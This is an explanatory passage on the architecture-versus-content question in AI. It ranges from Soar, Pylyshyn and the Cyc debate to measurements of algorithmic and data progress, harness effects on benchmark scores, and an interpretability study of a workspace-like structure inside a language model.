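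The benefit from reinforcement is also hard to interpret because reinforcement could have improved a general reasoning process or made the model more likely to use separate skills it had already acquired from text. The two copies started from the same weights and practised the same problems, but one transferred its skill much better than the other. The amount of transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as on how the model's abilities are organised.

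Transfer also depends on the subject. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after reinforcement learning in other fields, but mostly needed specific training for logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. Mathematics, programming and science are common in the text that models are first trained on, which again suggests that some of the transfer brings out what the models had already learned.

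Evidence from 2026 also points to specialisation within models. For example, Claude Opus 5 improved unevenly across puzzle games, and disabling a model's neurons for language and its neurons for physical reasoning had largely separate effects.

These results concern improvements to particular skills, but improving the learner can have much broader effects, as we would expect from the table of three kinds of mind. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Others soon used it, or close variants, to classify images, predict protein structures and play chess. Each system still had to learn its own domain from its own data, and skill at translation did not help with predicting protein structures.

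## Can what a mind works on be separated from how it is organised?

Transformers built for different jobs have much the same design and differ mainly in what they have learned. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, similarly thought that a mind has a fixed architecture that works on changing content. The idea comes from computers, where the same machine can run a payroll program or a game.

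In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) presented an architecture that they hoped would underlie general intelligent behaviour. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes this kind of architecture as infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies knowledge for any task, rather than a method for solving one problem.

Soar's developers sum up the division as *behaviour = architecture × content*. For a baseball pitcher in his first professional game, the content includes the rules, what he knows about the batter, and the goal of getting the batter out. The architecture brings relevant knowledge into working memory and selects one action at a time.

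Suppose a baseball pitcher modelled in Soar doesn't know which pitch to throw. Soar treats the choice as a smaller problem, works through the likely result of each pitch, and stores the answer as a new rule. The next time, it can choose at once. The pitcher now behaves differently, but only the content of his mind has changed, because the procedure for turning solved problems into rules was there from the start. Soar's developers could explain in the same way how a learner driver stops having to think about changing gear.

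### What beliefs can't change

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a test for telling architecture from content. If a process changes sensibly when a person's beliefs or goals change, it depends on content. The architecture is whatever beliefs and goals can't alter in this way, though drugs or a brain injury might.

Pylyshyn applied the test to mental images. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had people memorise a map of an imaginary island and then picture a speck flying from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart, which suggested that the mind stores images in something like a picture that it has to scan. Pylyshyn pointed out that people know a speck takes longer to fly further, and may have timed the imagined flight to match. When he gave people a different task with the memorised map, such as stating the compass direction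 from one landmark to another, distance no longer affected the time they took. An effect that disappears when the task changes is poor evidence about the architecture.

Pylyshyn's test doesn't distinguish innate abilities from learned ones. A literate adult who sees the word "red" in green ink will be slow to name the colour of the ink, because she can't stop herself from reading the word, even when she knows it is irrelevant and wants to ignore it. By this test, that part of reading looks like architecture, although everyone who reads had to learn how.

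### Edges and butterflies

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky divided the mind's complexity into hardwired, learned and momentary. The human visual cortex has built-in machinery for handling edges, but it has no built-in knowledge of butterflies. A person learns the concept of a butterfly and may keep it for life, while the thought that there is a butterfly on the windowsill lasts a few seconds. The same division fits a language model reasonably well:

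| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardwired** | Layout of the visual cortex | Network design and training procedure |
| **Learned** | Concept of a butterfly | Weights |
| **Momentary** | Thought about the butterfly on the windowsill | Activity while the model processes one text |

Three categories are better than two, because with only two, "content" covers both a lifelong concept and a passing thought. But the line between hardwired and learned is less clear than the example suggests, since even the machinery for detecting edges seems to need experience. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported that kittens that had seen only vertical stripes had hardly any cells in their visual cortex that responded to horizontal ones.

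A network can also acquire such machinery entirely through training. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, started with random weights and learned from about 1.2 million photographs. Many units in its first layer became edge detectors, although nobody had programmed them to.

### One machine's organisation is another's data

The same thing can be architecture at one level and content at another. A word processor offers the same commands whatever letter someone writes with it, so it is architecture for the letters. But the computer running it stores it as a file like any other, so at that level it is content.

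Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a universal machine can imitate any other computing machine if it receives a description of that machine as data. In an old handheld games console, the chip is fixed and the games are content, but on a phone that imitates the console, the description of the chip is content too. Any organisation that a computer can imitate can therefore be content in some settings, so anyone who calls something architecture has to say at which level.

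The distinction is still meaningful even though it depends on the choice of level. The old console's chip stays the same when the player changes the game, and this is true even if a phone can imitate the chip. Imitation also takes more computation. If the phone needs 50 of its own steps for each step of the old chip, it must be at least 50 times as fast to keep up. A person could in principle carry out the phone's program with pencil and paper, but she would be too slow to finish a single screen of the game.

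The architecture account of general intelligence has to apply to a running program, at the level where its memories and processes interact. A laptop isn't generally intelligent just because it could run a generally intelligent program, given enough time and memory.

### Is architecture overrated?

After working on EURISKO, the program that revised its own rules of thumb, Douglas Lenat decided that AI researchers cared too much about architecture. He thought programs learned slowly mainly because they had so little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, including facts such as that people who have died stay dead. He expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would be able to read, ask questions and learn for itself. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha called content the bottleneck to achieving AI and wrote that they had changed Cyc's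 program only when new content required it.

Hanson defended this view in a debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He accepted that people could criticise many of Cyc's choices, but thought Lenat's lesson was reasonable and that no other source of knowledge came near Cyc's size and scope. The disagreement mattered to both men because, if knowledge is the bottleneck, a better architecture won't suddenly produce a far more capable AI.

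Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture. He argued that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", but couldn't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He thought Cyc was worse off because a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc's software. A mind with the right architecture, he believed, would pick up the facts by itself.

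An experiment from the 1930s supports him on this point. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months and treated the two alike. Gua was at first better at obeying spoken requests, but she never learned to say a word. Chimpanzees' poor vocal control partly explains this, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees raised among people fail to learn algebra.

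Language models are a harder case for both sides. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program, defines and trains a copy of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in about 600 lines of code, not counting the large libraries it uses to do the arithmetic. At 50 characters a line, that is about 30 kilobytes. The 124 million weights produced by training take up about 250 megabytes at two bytes each, more than 8,000 times as much, so most of the information in the finished system came from text.

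This seems to support Lenat and Hanson, but they were wrong about how machines would get the knowledge. Hanson expected AI systems to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, and Cyc's tens of millions of hand-written facts and rules contributed little to their success. Yudkowsky was right that hand-entered statements would not be enough, although the learner that succeeded was simpler than he expected.

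The comparison of file sizes also assumes that weights are content. Some weights store facts, but others carry out procedures, as in the small network that learned to add by rotating around a circle. Lenat meant knowledge that a person could state in a sentence, and much of what a network learns cannot be stated that way. While a trained model answers a question, its weights usually stay fixed and only the text changes, so by Newell's standard the weights belong to the architecture. During training, the weights change and are what the architecture works on. Anyone asking whether architecture or content matters more therefore has to specify what stays fixed and what varies.

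### Different networks, similar text

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the changes responsible. They measured a new method's advantage by how much less computation it needs to predict text as accurately as the old one.

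Most of the changes had small effects. Different activation functions, ways of marking word order and training schedules each reduced the computation by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would have given a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of network, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

The older network was an LSTM, the leading design for text before the transformer. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access each earlier word directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much computation as even an early kind of transformer.

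Organisation makes a large difference, and the difference grows with the scale of training. Soar's multiplication sign is therefore a fair description. The benefit of a better network depends on how much text and computation it is trained with, so asking how much each contributes separately makes as little sense as asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length and how much from its width.

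The same fact makes progress in design hard to measure. Suppose developers train the same improved type of transformer each year, using about four times as much computation as the year before. Its advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year even though its design hasn't changed, while its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues add that few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing, in which case the pattern partly reflects what they were looking for. It also gives an extreme model of how algorithms and computation might interact:

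$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the computation used in training. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A further to 20 adds nothing unless T also rises. With both at 20, capability is 400.

### Similar networks, different text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the text as well as the training recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe (a network design and its training method) and one public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and collections, and gave them ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

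The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection contained only web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. The latest drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to select text that would improve a model. At the largest budget, newer text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might come from better data.

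This result is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. GPT-2 is already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the change from LSTMs, where they found the largest gain. Both groups found that later changes to the network saved only a modest amount of computation. Patel and Han suspect that the newer recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment on small models can't measure. They think careful selection of text might matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer material.

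Over this narrow range of designs, improvements to content and to organisation were nearly independent, and their effects were closer to additive than multiplicative. At one budget, adding a fixed bonus for each recipe to a fixed bonus for each collection accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

Which text is better depends on the test. The Pile, a later collection that includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the earliest collection. Patel and Han put this down to their tests, whose questions are in ordinary English prose. The Pile might have done better than the earliest collection on a test of patent law.

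Training data can also change how a network works, as well as what it knows. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and her colleagues trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each example showed a few characters with their labels and then one to identify. When examples of the same character came in clusters and there were many rare characters, the network learned to use the labels given in each example, so it could identify characters it had never seen before. When the characters were few and evenly spread, it memorised a label for each. LSTMs, another kind of network, did not learn to use the examples this way even with the clustered data. The ability to learn from examples therefore depended on both the network's design and the pattern of its training data.

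### One model, different software

The software around a trained model, its harness, can change while the weights stay the same. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, with two different harnesses. With the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used OpenAI features that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

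The two famous scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize gives the scores for all of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same setting, the memory features add about 36 to 80 percentage points. Extra reasoning makes a big difference when the model has to rely on its notes, but almost none when it keeps its earlier reasoning. In the cases that both harnesses solved, the model used about half as many tokens when it kept its earlier reasoning, probably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

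OpenAI had already found this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

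These experiments come closer than the others to changing organisation alone, since everything the model learned in training stays the same. But they don't completely separate organisation from content. A harness controls which information reaches the model at each move, so the two systems have different information to work with.

In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict where patrols would move. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Each program was content when the model produced it as text, and then became a working part of the system that played the game. Turing's point about programs and data therefore matters in practice, because a system that writes software for itself can change its organisation while its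 weights stay fixed.

Researchers then have to decide whether to test the bare model or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose how its parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. Researchers who tested only the bare model would also learn little about what users get. Burnell and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence depends on its harness, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

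Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues therefore want the people who provide the human baseline to have the same tools as the system.

What happened with Astra is perhaps most like a person relying on written notes because she can't remember her own reasoning from a minute ago. A calculator is a weaker comparison because it does one narrow job. There is a strong case for counting a memory that helps in almost every domain as part of the system.

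### A workspace that nobody designed

Engineers add a harness to a model by hand, but training can also organise the model internally. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a kind of organisation that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. According to *global workspace theory*, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly unconsciously. A few items at a time enter a shared workspace, where the other processes can use them. People can then talk about these items and reason with them. For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan about where to go shopping with the control of breathing.

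A language model passes text through a series of layers. For each word it keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer can read and add to. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted to find patterns in those numbers that correspond to words the model is ready to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. For each layer ℓ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

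Here h with the subscripts ℓ and t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the word in position t. The fraction measures how a small change in those numbers affects the final layer at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. E means an average over many positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging picks out patterns that generally make the model more likely to output a word, and leaves out effects specific to one text. The result is a pattern for each word (strictly, each token) in the model's vocabulary.

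Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The pattern for "spider" is active in the model's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the phrase nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time.

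Another experiment tested whether different processes use the same pattern. The researchers made the same change in several sentences, replacing the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China", and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. The method was less reliable over a wider range of subjects, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. It worked much better for countries than for numbers.

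Some processing doesn't go through these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Pylyshyn's test is a natural way to describe this, since the model kept writing Spanish regardless of what it would have reported about the language.

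The researchers also suppressed the ten most active patterns at every word, except those for words the model was about to say. Under the strongest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging whether a text is positive or negative hardly changed. With the patterns suppressed, the model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Writing seems to partly make up for the suppressed internal workspace, as notes do for a poor memory.

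Like the workspace in the theory, this one has a small capacity. About 25 patterns are typically active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the workspace at any time.

The method looks for words, so its finding that words matter could be a product of the method itself. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used a different method to find the model's representation of an unspoken concept, then split that representation into two parts. Swapping the part made of word patterns changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which contained most of the variation, changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from affecting the word patterns later on. This is good evidence that the word patterns have a special role. The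 word-based method still misses concepts that need more than one token, and it may find only part of the structure.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the brain's architecture in a machine. In the theory, separate processors compete to enter the workspace and receive signals back from it in loops. A transformer has no obviously separate processors, and within a single pass, information moves only forwards through the layers. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the brain version of the theory, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They note that the Anthropic team was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions.

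Training, rather than the transformer's code, produced this workspace, so it is learned in Yudkowsky's sense. It appears only in a middle band of layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end, and the code gives those layers no special role. But the workspace also fits Newell's description of an architecture, because it stays in place while its contents change and serves questions about spiders, countries and languages alike. This makes it hard to classify in a theory that treats everything learned as content.

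The engineers' design may still have made a workspace likely. They gave every layer access to the same list of numbers, where a workspace could easily form. Researchers could test how much the workspace depends on that design and how much on human writing by looking for it in other kinds of network trained on the same text.
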